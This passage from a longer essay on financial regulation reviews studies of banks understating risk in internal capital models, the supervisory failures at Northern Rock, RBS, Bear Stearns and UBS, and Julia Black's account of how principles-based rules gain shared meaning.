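The error was proportionally largest for the loans that looked safest. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average probability of default of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the borrowers defaulted. For every €100 of unsecured lending in this group, banks needed €1.90 of capital under the reported figures, but would have needed €6.10 under the actual default rate. Behn and colleagues roughly estimated that using actual default rates throughout would have raised the capital these banks needed for unsecured lending by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

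A recession could explain some of this gap, since a PD is supposed to be an average over good and bad years, but the gap lasted through the recovery to 2012. The same banks' estimates for loans with fixed risk weights were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards, so they could evidently estimate default rates reasonably well when the estimates did not affect their capital.

The interest rates suggest that the use test did not work. If a bank's reported estimates had guided its lending, loans with lower PDs should have had lower interest rates, but banks charged more for them. Behn and colleagues conclude that the banks knew about the risk. This conclusion is less certain than their main finding because they had to work out the interest rates from other records and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

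Banks' estimated default probabilities for existing loans hardly changed when a portfolio moved to the new approach, and a sudden drop would probably have attracted a supervisor's attention. The problem was mainly in new lending. Banks underestimated defaults on loans made in the year after the reform by more than on loans made in the year before it. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about one point in 2010.

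Loan officers may have produced this result by leaving out unfavourable information that is hard to verify, such as doubts about a company's managers. Competition could also have produced it. Suppose five banks make honest but imperfect estimates for the same company. The bank with the most optimistic estimate needs the least capital and can offer the cheapest loan, so it tends to win the business. Its loans will then be riskier than its model predicts, even though nobody has tried to mislead the supervisor. Behn and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they doubt that it is the whole explanation because of the higher interest rates. They also say that their study is not about outright fraud.

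Supervisors had less chance than the researchers of seeing the pattern, because they examined models one at a time, with a few years of data for each, and did not have the interest rates.

### Banks with little capital to spare

If banks understate risk to save capital, the banks closest to the minimum capital requirement should do it most. Behn and colleagues found this pattern in Germany, where banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default (PDs) for the same company in the same year. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) tested the idea in the United States with syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower. Each bank reports its own PD for the borrower, so any differences must come from the banks.

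Plosser and Santos's data covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans from 2010 to 2013. For each loan, they compared each bank's reported probability of default (PD) with the median across the banks that reported one. A bank whose capital ratio was one percentage point lower reported PDs 0.07 percentage points lower on average. The gap for a whole portfolio between banks with little capital and banks with plenty could reach one percentage point. They estimated that a gap of this size could change the risk-weighted assets of a typical loan by a third. Slides on *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* give a lower maximum of 20%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

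Plosser and Santos also tested more innocent explanations for the link between low capital and low PDs. The link remained when they compared each bank with itself over time, which rules out lasting differences in appetite for risk as the cause. Such differences might have led some banks both to keep less capital and to see borrowers as safer. Poor modelling skill should produce errors in both directions, not consistently low estimates. The link was also stronger for large loans, where a low estimate saves more capital, and for privately owned borrowers, about whom outsiders know less. At banks with little capital, the reported PDs also explained less of the variation in the interest rates that the banks charged.

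The study has two limits. It compares banks' estimates with one another and not with actual defaults, so a low estimate could still have been right. Also, some of the banks were in a trial period in which their models did not yet set their legal capital requirement, although they had good reason to develop models that would eventually produce a low requirement.

The German and American findings are hard to reconcile on which borrowers' risk banks understated most. The capital formula is steepest at low probabilities of default (PDs), so cutting a low estimate saves more capital than cutting a high one by the same amount. Behn and colleagues therefore expected more understatement for safe borrowers, and found it. Plosser and Santos found that banks short of capital lowered their estimates more for risky borrowers. They explained this with the same curve, since a bank must cut a high PD further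 to save as much capital. Because the curve was used to explain opposite patterns, neither pattern is strong evidence for the explanation. The comparisons between banks with more and less capital are better evidence, because both teams made the same prediction and found the same result.

Trading losses provide another test, with a much clearer standard of accuracy. Begley and colleagues collected 497 quarterly reports from some of the largest banks in the US, Europe and Canada for 2002 to 2013. With 63 trading days in a quarter, an accurate 99% model should produce an average of 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The average over the whole period was close to that, at 0.54, but the models look less accurate when the results are divided into shorter periods.

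| Period | Average exceptions per quarter |
|---|---|
| Expected from an accurate model | 0.63 |
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |

Before the crisis, the models appeared too cautious. During the crisis, the average bank had about six exceptions a year, enough to put it in the yellow zone. Five years of good backtests had therefore given supervisors little warning of how the models would perform when markets fell.

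Surprise could explain much of this change, since prices moved more than anyone expected from their data. To separate surprise from incentives, Begley and colleagues compared each bank with itself over time and removed changes that affected all banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, more than twice the average. The link was stronger when the financial system was under stress and at banks where trading was a larger part of the business.

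Still, the banks worst prepared for the crisis may have lost capital and had failing models at the same time. Begley and colleagues therefore compared banks on either side of the line between the green and yellow zones. A bank with four exceptions in the past year has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, which would bring closer scrutiny and a higher multiplier. A bank that has just crossed the line already faces much of this, so it has less reason to avoid another exception. Banks just over the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just under it. The difference in model quality between a bank with four exceptions and one with five is probably too small to explain such a large jump.

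Sizova later found evidence of underreporting in a larger set of trading data. A bank can lower its figure without entering false numbers, because regulators accept several ways of calculating value at risk. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that reported risk differed systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the amount of past data used, and that banks with little equity chose less conservative methods. Each choice may be defensible on its own, so detecting the bias requires comparing the choices of many banks with their capital levels.

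### Honest disagreement and thin data

Banks also disagree for reasons other than saving capital. In the American data, one bank's estimated default probabilities were on average 25% below the median for the same loans, but another's were 69% above it. The second bank's estimates raised its own capital requirement, so it was probably not gaming the rules.

To measure this disagreement, the Basel Committee asked 32 large international banks to estimate the risk of lending to the same governments, banks and companies. *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) reports that the banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but disagreed about how risky they were. As a result, two banks with the same loans, the same capital and a true capital ratio of 10% could, in the extreme case, report ratios of 8% and 12%, although the effect was smaller for most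 banks.

The estimates were closest together for companies and furthest apart for governments. The committee thought a shortage of data might be part of the reason, because the borrowers in the exercise were of a kind that rarely defaults. For example, if a bank has 1,000 borrowers and each has a 0.1% chance of defaulting in a year, independently of the others, there is a 37% chance that none of them will default. If the true probability is twice as high, the chance is still 14%. After one year without defaults, the bank can't tell which probability is right, and under the formula the higher one could require far more capital. Real defaults tend to cluster in recessions, so a run of good years can be even more misleading.

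Supervisors also contributed to the differences, because national authorities did not all apply the standards in the same way. The Basel Committee ran a similar exercise for trading models, in which 15 banks calculated the risk of the same invented portfolios (*Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)*, 2013). When it repeated the exercise, it found that results typically varied more for complex positions. It also warned that invented portfolios show how much banks' results could differ, not how much they do differ for the assets banks actually own.

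These exercises show that two competent banks can reach very different figures in good faith. Thin data explain why estimates spread in both directions, and why they spread most where defaults are rarest, but not why low estimates come disproportionately from banks that are short of capital, or why the same German banks were more accurate when their estimates did not affect their capital requirements. A supervisor would still find it very hard to prove whether a particular bank's low estimate came from thin data or from a wish to hold less capital, because where the data allow a range of reasonable answers, a bank can choose the low end and defend its choice.

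### Models compared with fixed weights

Defenders of internal models point out that the alternative is also inaccurate. A fixed weight of 100% for all company loans is wrong for almost all of them, and it rewards banks for lending to the weakest companies. Models do much better at telling borrowers apart. The Basel Committee's exercise found strong agreement on the ranking of borrowers. Behn and colleagues, who are critics of the system, found that approved German models were better than those still awaiting approval at separating companies that later defaulted from those that did not. Most of the variation in average risk weights between banks also came from real differences in their assets, as the committee had intended.

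But good ranking does not guarantee enough capital. If a bank halves every PD, its borrowers stay in the same order but its capital requirement falls, by 38% in the mortgage example. The German banks that adopted models increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that did not. They favoured companies with low PDs, which was one of the aims of the reform, but they also underestimated these companies' default rates the most.

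The loan studies can't show how much internal models contributed to the crisis of 2007–08, because their data on banks' estimates begin in 2008 or later. They also don't compare the harm from understated risk with the benefits of better-directed lending. Behn and colleagues leave that comparison open, but they favour simpler rules with less discretion for banks and doubt that supervisors could solve the problem by writing the models themselves. A bank that knows how a model works can look for borrowers whose risk the model underestimates. The next version of the international standards, Basel III, kept internal models but added limits that depend less on them, such as a minimum ratio of capital to total assets.

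## How supervision failed at Northern Rock, RBS and the US investment banks

The best evidence on why banks failed in 2007 and 2008 comes from official inquiries into individual firms. For Northern Rock, the main ones are an internal audit by the FSA and the House of Commons Treasury Committee's Fifth Report, *The run on the Rock*, published in January 2008. In some of these inquiries regulators were investigating their own work, which makes their admissions more convincing than their excuses.

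### Northern Rock's funding

Northern Rock had been a building society, a mortgage lender owned by its customers. In the ten years to 2007 it became a listed bank and the UK's fifth-largest mortgage lender, according to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009). It had only 72 branches and could not collect enough savings to fund all the mortgages it wanted to make, so it got most of its money from investors and other banks, which is known as wholesale funding.

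Northern Rock raised money mainly through securitisation. It made mortgages, bundled them, sold investors bonds repaid from the borrowers' payments, and used the proceeds to make more mortgages. At the end of 2006, these bonds provided 40% of its funding and other wholesale sources about 30%. *The Sub-Prime Crisis, the Credit Crunch, Northern Rock and Beyond* (Hall, 2009) gives the main figures from the bank's balance sheet at the end of June 2007.

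| | £ billion | Share of total assets |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | 113.5 | 100% |
| Mortgages | 87.9 | 77% |
| Customers' deposits | 30.1 | 27% |
| Shareholders' equity | 1.95 | 1.7% |

Northern Rock's assets were 58 times its equity, so a loss of less than 2% on those assets would have wiped out its shareholders. Its official capital ratio looked much healthier because mortgages had low risk weights.

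Most of its borrowers, however, were still paying on time. The more urgent weakness was that its mortgages ran for decades, while the bank had to keep finding new lenders and bond buyers to fund them. While it could find them, the business was very efficient, with costs of only about 30% of income. But if the markets closed, the bank could run out of cash even if its mortgages were sound. Hall notes that it had arranged only $2.3 billion of emergency credit and that the FSA did not know how little it had.

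### Model approval, the dividend and the run

On 29 June 2007 the FSA approved Northern Rock's internal models under Basel II, and the bank's capital requirement fell from that day. In its half-year results, published on 25 July and quoted by the blog Not a sheep maybe a goat (2007), the bank said the benefits of Basel II allowed it to raise its interim dividend by 30%. It also planned to pay out half of its underlying earnings in future. The Irish Times' *Northern Rock ups dividend 30%* reports that the bank announced plans that day to buy back shares and repeated an earlier warning that higher interest rates would slow its profit growth.

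The bank was therefore planning to return capital to shareholders as its funding became more expensive. The Treasury Committee thought the FSA was wrong to let the bank weaken its balance sheet while the FSA itself was worried about liquidity, meaning banks' ability to find cash when they need it. Property Week, summarising a report in The Times, said the bank had also broken its capital rules about six months before it collapsed, without telling shareholders. If so, the FSA approved the bank's models soon after it had broken the existing rules.

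The approval may still have been reasonable as a judgment about mortgage defaults, which were low. But the Basel II formula measured losses from defaults and took no account of whether a bank could renew its borrowing. The dividend did not cause the bank's collapse, because the directors cancelled it after the run. The episode mainly shows what the FSA was paying attention to. Weeks before the bank ran out of money, the FSA had completed a long technical review of its default risk but had hardly examined the funding risk that caused the collapse.

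In August 2007 banks began to fear losses on risky American mortgages. Nobody knew which banks held these mortgages, so banks kept their cash and stopped lending to one another. UK banks had fairly little direct exposure to the mortgages, but Northern Rock could no longer sell its bonds or refinance its borrowing. It looked for a buyer, failed to find one, and asked the Bank of England for emergency support.

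According to the Treasury Committee, the BBC reported the request at 8.30 pm on Thursday 13 September. The authorities confirmed it at 7 am the next day, hoping to reassure depositors. Instead, long queues formed outside branches, and the bank's website later crashed. This was the first run on a British bank since Victorian times.

Depositors had good reason to queue, because deposit insurance covered all of the first £2,000 but only 90% of the next £33,000. Someone with £35,000 in the bank could lose £3,300 and might wait months for the rest. The queues disappeared after 17 September, when the Treasury guaranteed all existing deposits. The National Audit Office puts withdrawals during the run at just over £4.6 billion, while Hall says they eventually passed £12 billion. By the end of December Northern Rock owed the Bank of England more than £25 billion, and the government nationalised it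 in February 2008.

### What the FSA's auditors found

The FSA meant its supervision of Northern Rock to be "close and continuous". Its internal auditors examined what its staff had done between January 2005 and 9 August 2007, and published a summary in March 2008. The comparison below draws on two accounts of the audit, Moore's *The blame game* (2008) and Pollock's *FSA's many failings* (2008).

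| Part of supervision | Standard or comparison | Northern Rock |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings with the bank | An average of 43 for the five largest retail banks | Eight, of which five were on one day and two by telephone |
| Time between full reviews | Two years, as the supervisory team proposed | Three years, as managers decided |
| Plan to reduce the risks found | One for every other "high impact" firm | None |
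| Records | Formal notes of key meetings | None before the February 2006 review, and a typed record of part of one of the five meetings in April 2007 |

The FSA also assigned Northern Rock to supervisors with little recent experience of banks. Until June 2006 the bank belonged to a department that mainly supervised insurers. It then moved to a team whose only other major firm was an insurer, and it joined other banks only in February 2007. Three successive heads of department were responsible for it, but none met its senior managers, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008).

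Staff shortages contributed to the failure of supervision. The FSA had been cutting supervisors in the belief that it needed fewer but better ones, and the department responsible for large banks lost 20 people in four years. Those who remained were busy with takeovers of other banks, the conversion of the insurer Standard Life into a listed company, and Basel II. The auditors thought this had displaced basic work on risks such as liquidity. Checking banks' models took up time that supervisors could have used to ask how the banks funded their lending.

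These gaps were so damaging because each part of the system depended on the others. Leaving three years between full reviews was defensible only if supervisors were in regular contact with the bank and reassessed it when something changed. The team did not seem to know that close and continuous supervision included this reassessment. It also failed to record the bank's growing risks in the FSA's database, where an entry might have prompted senior staff to ask questions. Black concludes that the FSA as a whole believed the bank was being monitored far more than it was.

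Even when staff followed the FSA's procedures, those procedures could require too little. In February 2006, the team supervising Northern Rock gave the risk review panel the information that the FSA required, but the requirements did not include any developed financial analysis. A simple comparison with other mortgage lenders would have shown Northern Rock's fast growth, thin margins and unusual funding. The panel picked out only a few matters for close supervision, one of which was the finance director's approaching retirement.

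Black says the FSA ranked Northern Rock relatively low for impact, whereas the auditors treated it as a high-impact firm. The auditors' account is probably more accurate, because they had the FSA's own records. If so, the neglect is harder to excuse, since the FSA was not deliberately saving its effort for more important firms.

The auditors found that the FSA had expected the Bank of England to make sure that no bank ran out of cash in a crisis. This assumption helps to explain why nobody worried, because it gave supervisors little reason to test whether a bank could survive without new funding.

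### Who was to blame at Northern Rock

The Treasury Committee held Northern Rock's directors mainly responsible, because they had followed a "reckless business model" that depended too heavily on wholesale funding. It also found that the FSA had "systematically failed" in its duty. The regulator had not acted on the bank's rapid growth or the fall in its share price from February 2007, and had not made the board properly test how the bank would cope with a crisis. The MPs also objected that the FSA had let the chairman and the chief executive take their posts without relevant financial qualifications.

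The bank's executives told the committee that the business model was a good one, that their stress tests had been sufficient, and that events had been "wholly unexpected". It was unusual for so many funding markets to close at once. But the FSA and the Bank of England had both warned earlier in 2007 that credit might become harder to get, and the bank's published accounts showed how much it depended on credit. The FSA did not apply its own warning to the bank most exposed to the danger.

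Better supervision might not have saved Northern Rock. The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, acknowledged that its work had fallen below an acceptable standard but said it was impossible to judge whether this had affected the outcome (Langton, 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*). By February 2007, when the bank finally joined a team that supervised other banks, its funding model was well established and would have been slow to change. A supervisor who had insisted on larger emergency credit lines in 2005 or 2006 would have had a much better chance of saving it. The Treasury Committee, however, concluded that the FSA's failure had contributed significantly to the bank's difficulties.

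The FSA's board treated the Northern Rock affair as a failure to carry out its policy, not a fault in the policy. According to the press release carried by Mondo Visione, the board reaffirmed its support for "more principles-based regulation" on the day the FSA published the audit, and repeated that firms' own boards and managers had the main responsibility. The auditors had given some grounds for this view, since they found that the FSA supervised Northern Rock much less intensively than other big banks, which included RBS.

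### Royal Bank of Scotland

In October 2007, a few weeks after the run on Northern Rock, RBS led a group of three banks that bought the Dutch bank ABN AMRO for about €71 billion. A year later RBS needed emergency loans from the Bank of England to fund itself, and the government eventually put in £45.5 billion to prevent its collapse.

The FSA's board explained the collapse in the Financial Services Authority's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011). Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2011) lists the six causes that it gave:

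- RBS had too little capital, because of its managers' decisions and because the international rules allowed it.
- It relied too heavily on short-term wholesale funding.
- Investors doubted the quality of its loans and other assets, which the FSA had done little to analyse.
- It lost large sums in credit trading, and both the bank and the FSA had underestimated how bad these losses could be.
- It bought ABN AMRO without properly considering the risks or investigating what it was buying.
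- The whole banking system was in crisis, and the weaker banks were the most likely to fail.

The rules that regulators had agreed allowed RBS to operate with dangerously weak capital and liquidity. The FSA estimated that RBS's best-quality capital at the end of 2007 would have been only about 2% of risk-weighted assets under the stricter definitions in Basel III. That was too little to absorb a bad acquisition, and RBS had just made a very large one, ABN AMRO. Before the deal, RBS had received two ring binders and a CD of information from ABN AMRO. It could not easily demand more because the takeover was contested, but it could have withdrawn.

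The FSA did not stop the purchase or seriously test whether RBS could afford it. It mostly left large banks' strategy to their managers. According to Funds Europe, it later admitted that it had focused too much on how firms treated customers and had provided "insufficient challenge" to RBS. A core team of fewer than ten people supervised a group with about £1.9 trillion of assets. Only one of the 61 major topics that the FSA's directors discussed between January 2006 and July 2007 concerned the soundness of banks.

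These priorities had political support. The FSA's board argued in 2011 that if its staff had demanded more capital or liquidity before the crisis, they would have faced complaints that they were heavy-handed and were damaging London's competitiveness. This is probably true, given the pressure for "light touch" regulation at the time, but it is also a convenient argument for the FSA, which would have kept its legal powers despite the complaints.

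The FSA concluded that poor decisions by RBS's managers and board ultimately caused the bank's failure, while weak international rules made a crisis much more likely, according to Finextra's *FSA publishes report into failure of RBS*. MPs on the Treasury Committee judged the FSA more harshly. In October 2012, they concluded that the regulator should have intervened early in the takeover of ABN AMRO, and could still have done so late in the process, though with more difficulty, according to the committee's *FSA should have intervened in RBS takeover of ABN AMRO*. They wanted a regulator confident enough to intervene even if this caused some short-term instability.

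The supervisory failures at Northern Rock included missed meetings, lost records and inexperienced staff, which a regulator can fix by running its existing system properly. That would not have been enough at RBS, because the system itself directed supervisors to concentrate on structures and reporting lines. More meetings on those subjects would not have covered the price RBS paid for ABN AMRO.

### The SEC's voluntary programme

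The SEC, the US securities regulator, had less power over the big American investment banks than the FSA had over RBS. It regulated their broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that trade securities for themselves and for customers. As Compliance Week explains, US law gave no agency authority over the parent companies, where much of the risk was. The European Union would have supervised the firms' European operations itself unless they had a suitable supervisor at home. To avoid this, the firms volunteered for SEC supervision, according to SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC's Requests For Additional Authority*.

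The SEC created the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme for US investment banks in 2004. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley joined. They agreed to let the SEC examine each firm's whole corporate group, and in return they could use their own risk models to calculate capital. Ford describes the programme as based on Basel II and argues that the SEC did not examine the models well enough, so flawed methods increased the risk to the whole financial system.

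The SEC's 2004 rule changed how the largest broker-dealers valued risky securities when calculating their capital. Many accounts of the crisis wrongly say that it removed a limit on borrowing, allowing investment banks to borrow more than 30 times their capital when they could previously borrow no more than 12 or 15 times. The old limit applied to broker-dealers and not to their parent companies, and the largest broker-dealers had long used a different test, which compared their capital with what customers owed them.

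Figures from before the rule also contradict the story. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined four of the five parent companies and found that three had assets of at least 28 times their equity in 1998, a higher ratio than in 2006. Borrowing did rise in the years just before the crisis, but the SEC had not abolished a ceiling that would have stopped it. The more defensible criticism is that the SEC let firms use models that could reduce their required capital, and had no firm limit on the whole group's borrowing as a backstop.

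Bear Stearns was the smallest of the five and had invested heavily in mortgage securities. In one week of March 2008, its lenders and customers withdrew so much that its reserve of cash and easily sold assets fell from about $18 billion to $2 billion. Many of the loans it had taken out were secured on good collateral, and both the firm and the SEC had assumed that lenders would keep renewing such loans, but the lenders refused. The bank JPMorgan Chase then bought Bear Stearns with support from the Federal Reserve.

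*SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), an audit by the SEC's independent inspector general, found that Bear Stearns was meeting the programme's capital and liquidity requirements when it collapsed. SEC staff had known about its concentration in mortgages, its heavy borrowing and weaknesses in its risk management, but had not made the firm reduce them. The SEC had also approved four of the five firms to use the new method before its staff had finished inspecting them.

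According to a news report reposted by Evening Spark (2008) and based on an unedited version of the audit, SEC staff asked whether Bear Stearns was planning to raise capital but did not press it to do so, even informally. They could not have forced it under the programme, but that does not explain why they failed to try persuasion, the only tool they had.

The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme on 26 September 2008. By then it had no independent investment banks left. Lehman had gone bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a takeover, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report* quotes Cox as saying "voluntary regulation does not work". Voluntary membership was a serious weakness, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Northern Rock and RBS failed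 under compulsory supervision. SEC staff argued similarly, in their response to the inspector general, that events had raised questions about the supervision of every kind of financial institution.

### How UBS missed its mortgage losses

The Swiss bank UBS lost about $18.7 billion on American mortgage investments in 2007. It explained the losses in a 2008 report to shareholders, which Black cites as evidence of the low status of risk staff in large banks. Many of the losses came from "super senior" securities. These were the safest slices of large bundles of mortgage bonds, because their owners would lose money only after the owners of every lower slice had lost everything. UBS insured some of these slices against the first few per cent of losses and then treated the whole position as hedged, so its value at risk showed almost no danger. Its analysts relied on the securities' top credit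 ratings and on price data from years when house prices were rising, and did not examine the underlying mortgages. When far more homeowners defaulted than the data implied, losses went well beyond the insured part. Because value at risk was so low, the positions that did the most damage had also required very little capital.

### What the failures have in common

In each case, people responsible for controlling risk relied on something they could check without judging whether the firm's plans were sensible. At Northern Rock this was an approved model and a complete set of review papers, at RBS a management structure, at Bear Stearns a capital ratio, and at UBS a risk report. Black finds in *Paradoxes and failures* that several kinds of flexible regulation before the crisis also concentrated, in practice, on auditable systems and processes. Such checks can be useful, but a firm can pass all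 of them and still make a disastrous bet.

Many of the questions that supervisors failed to pursue were simple, such as how long Northern Rock or Bear Stearns would survive if lenders stopped lending, or what RBS knew about the bank it was buying. These questions did not require better mathematics than the firms had, and at Northern Rock the most important facts were public. This weakens the argument that firms should judge risks because they know more than their regulators. The FSA knew enough to be worried about Northern Rock, but nobody there had the responsibility, the time and the confidence to act.

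The cases also call for different remedies. Principles 3 and 4 already gave the FSA the legal power to act, but it did not use them to challenge Northern Rock's funding or RBS's takeover. The SEC would have needed a new law to force Bear Stearns to raise capital. More staff and better records would have helped at Northern Rock, but at RBS supervisors also needed permission to question strategy. UBS is the hardest case for any regulator that depends on a firm's own assessment, because the bank's internal risk reports misled its own managers. A supervisor who read those reports carefully would have seen the same reassuring figures.

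## Why principles work only where people read them alike

The FSA's staff could not have determined from the word "adequate" in Principles 3 and 4 alone whether to challenge Northern Rock's funding or RBS's takeover of ABN AMRO. A theory of how people come to agree on what such words mean began in literary studies.

### From poems to rulebooks

Stanley Fish, an American literary critic, argued in *Is There a Text in This Class?* (1980) that a text has a stable meaning for a group of readers because they have learned to read in the same way. He called such a group an interpretive community. He once left a list of linguists' surnames on a blackboard and told his next class, who were studying seventeenth-century religious poetry, that it was a poem. The students found Christian symbols in the names because they knew what to look for in such a poem. Members of an interpretive community can't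 read a text however they please, since they have to persuade others who learned the same habits.

Black applied the idea to financial regulation in her book *Rules and Regulators* (1997). In her article "Regulatory Conversations" (2002), she studied the exchanges in which regulators, firms and their advisers settle, and sometimes dispute, what a rule means. Her claim that certainty comes from shared understanding rests on this work. Black and colleagues illustrate this claim with "consideration", which a contract must have under English law. Lawyers know that it means something of value given in return for a promise, but other people would be unlikely to guess that from the word.

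Drafters who favour principles accept that principles depend on the reader. According to the Australian Treasury's *The coherent principles approach to tax* (2019), a good principle is obvious "to someone who understands the law's context". A reader who doesn't know that context gets much less help from the principle.

### When more detail makes the law less certain

Black's claim needs testing because it would suit a regulator that prefers vague rules. The best evidence comes from nursing homes. In 1987 Australia introduced 31 broad standards, including a "homelike environment" and respect for residents' dignity. The United States had more than 500 federal standards by 1986, and most inspectors also had to check state rules, which brought the total to more than a thousand. In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) recall being embarrassed to describe the Australian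 standards to American officials and expecting inspectors to apply them inconsistently.

To find out, they sent an experienced nurse with the government's inspection team to each of 50 Australian homes. The nurse and the team separately rated the home on every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". American researchers had done similar checks by comparing the violations that two teams recorded at the same homes.

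| Inspections compared | Homes | Time between them | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, state and federal teams | 20 | About a month | Both teams recorded 8% of the violations |
| Tennessee, two state teams | 21 | One day | The second team recorded 25% of the first team's violations |
| New York and Massachusetts, state and independent teams | 13 | None | Both teams recorded 58% of the violations |
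| Australia, government team and nurse | 50 | None | Same rating in 88% of homes for "homelike environment"; correlation of 0.93 between total scores |

The Australian percentages look better partly because they count agreement that a home had met a standard, while the American ones count only violations. A rough conversion narrows the gap but does not close it. Homes in the Australian study met 18 of the 31 standards on average, so suppose two inspectors each fail a home on 13 and disagree about five, for 84% agreement. They would then share about two-thirds of their recorded failures. That is modestly better than the best American result and far better than the other two.

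American inspectors could not keep a thousand standards in mind, so the ones they checked depended on habit and on who was on the team. A pharmacist found pharmacy violations and a nurse found nursing ones. One inspector said that staff used about 10% of the state's regulations repeatedly and most never. Overlapping standards gave inspectors further discretion to record one incident under a serious heading, a minor heading or both.

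Inspectors also ignored rules when enforcing them would plainly have defeated their purpose. An inspector in Chicago found a man and a woman in adjoining rooms with a shared toilet, which the regulations prohibited. Neither could use the toilet, and moving would have upset them both. The inspector let the arrangement pass but warned the managers that another inspector might not.

However, the countries differed in more than wording. Australian governments, nursing-home owners, unions and consumer groups had negotiated the 31 standards together, and 93% of directors of nursing had taken a course on them. When 410 directors rated their own homes soon after an inspection, they agreed with the inspectors 92% of the time on average. The study therefore can't separate the effect of having few standards from the effect of teaching everyone to read them. This doesn't undermine Black's argument, since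 she attributes certainty to the shared reading, but a regulator that only shortened its rulebook might not get the same result.

John Braithwaite made a general version of the argument in "A Theory of Legal Certainty" (*Australian Journal of Legal Philosophy*, 2002). He thought rules gave more certainty than principles where the conduct was simple and stable and no great economic interests were involved. He expected principles to give more certainty where the conduct was complex, changing and worth a lot of money, because well-advised firms exploit the gaps between detailed rules, and every rule added to close a gap makes the system more complex. He favoured binding principles backed by non-binding rules, with enough discussion between regulators and firms to develop a shared understanding of what the principles require. Large banks clearly belong in his complex category, but the nursing-home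 study is only indirect evidence about them, because nursing homes have fewer lawyers and an inspector can see a bedsore more easily than a funding risk.

### Precise meanings that only insiders know

Black describes seven paradoxes in which principles-based regulation can have opposite effects at once, often for different people. Three concern how people read principles and respond to uncertainty about what they mean. The other four concern enforcement, firms' compliance departments, ethics and trust.

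The interpretive paradox is that general words acquire precise meanings in use. The rules of AIM, London's junior stock market, set no minimum for how much of a company's share capital had to be available to the public when it joined, but the London Stock Exchange, which runs AIM, had a rule of thumb of at least 10%. Advisers and companies in the market knew the figure, according to Black, so in practice AIM had a bright-line rule that a newcomer would not have found in the rulebook.

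Such rules can develop without anyone intending to hide them. A supervisor who answers the same question every month saves effort, and treats firms consistently, by giving the same answer each time. In other cases the regulator has made a definite policy decision but not written it into the rules. Enforcement can also make an exact rule less exact. Braithwaite and Braithwaite give the example of a speed limit of 60 where the police usually ignore anything up to about 65. Either way, someone who knows only the written law will misjudge what the authorities will accept.

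An unwritten figure works well enough as long as everyone it affects knows it. AIM's approved advisers made it likely that everyone did. Without such advisers, interpretive risk is greater, because a firm may fall short of a standard that supervisors settled among themselves years ago. That firm would be better off with a published rule, which it could at least read and argue against.

### Too much guidance, and lawyers who read differently

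Regulators can reduce this danger by explaining what they want, but their explanations can create a new problem, which Black calls the communicative paradox. A principle in plain language should tell a firm's managers what the regulator is trying to achieve. Under Treating Customers Fairly, however, the FSA explained one short principle through many speeches, policy documents and other papers. Compliance staff and lawyers searched every speech for hints that the FSA's approach had changed, and worried that they had missed something. This commentary was harder to use than a rulebook because nobody had organised it or said which parts counted.

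Black also finds a deeper cause in the different ways lawyers and regulators reason. Lawyers learn to interpret words using established methods and past decisions, and many legal terms have a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. Regulators ask what a rule is for and what would follow from each reading. They may decide a case on its merits without following an earlier one, or choose a case for enforcement partly to send a message to other firms. To a lawyer this can look arbitrary even when the regulator has a good reason for each decision. Black admits that she is describing types, since many regulators are lawyers and many lawyers in private practice are good at predicting what regulators will do.

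Black often heard that managers liked the FSA's approach while lawyers and compliance staff did not. Part of the critics' objection was probably that the FSA, rather than the courts, had the last word. Lawyers often advise on uncertain law, and Black suspects they would mind principles less if courts enforced them, though managers and regulators would mind them more. If she is right, clearer drafting would not have satisfied the critics.

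The FSA and a firm could not settle what a principle meant entirely between themselves. The Financial Services and Markets Tribunal heard appeals against the FSA's enforcement decisions, and after one of its cases in 2007 Black thought the Tribunal might require the FSA to be quite precise about what it expected, even where the rulebook was not. The FSA also proposed that guidance written by trade associations must not claim to limit the rights of third parties, such as customers. A comment in Felix Salmon's *Rules vs Principles in London* (2007) pointed out that someone who disliked the guidance could therefore still sue, which made it much less valuable to the industry. The comment also predicted that lawyers in trade associations and compliance departments would pull the system back towards rules.

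### Cautious firms with similar systems

Firms that can't tell how the regulator will read a principle may give up the freedom it offers. Schwarcz (2009), in *The 'Principles' Paradox*, argues that people who face unpredictable liability will probably adopt the most conservative reading, especially if they have enough money to be worth suing. The principle then works like a rule that nobody intended. Black includes this effect in her compliance paradox.

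In an invented example, a firm thinks a practice has a 90% chance of satisfying the regulator, but that being wrong would cost it £20 million through a penalty and bad publicity. The expected cost is 10% of £20 million, or £2 million, so the firm will spend up to that much on a more cautious alternative, even though its first choice was probably lawful. If its managers also fear for their jobs, they may spend more.

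Schwarcz's remedy is to protect people who exercise their judgment in good faith. The FSA offered something narrower, partial protection for firms that followed endorsed industry guidance. Such protection makes firms less afraid, but it also gives them a strong reason to do exactly what the guidance describes. They then treat the guidance as a detailed rule, and their practices become more alike.

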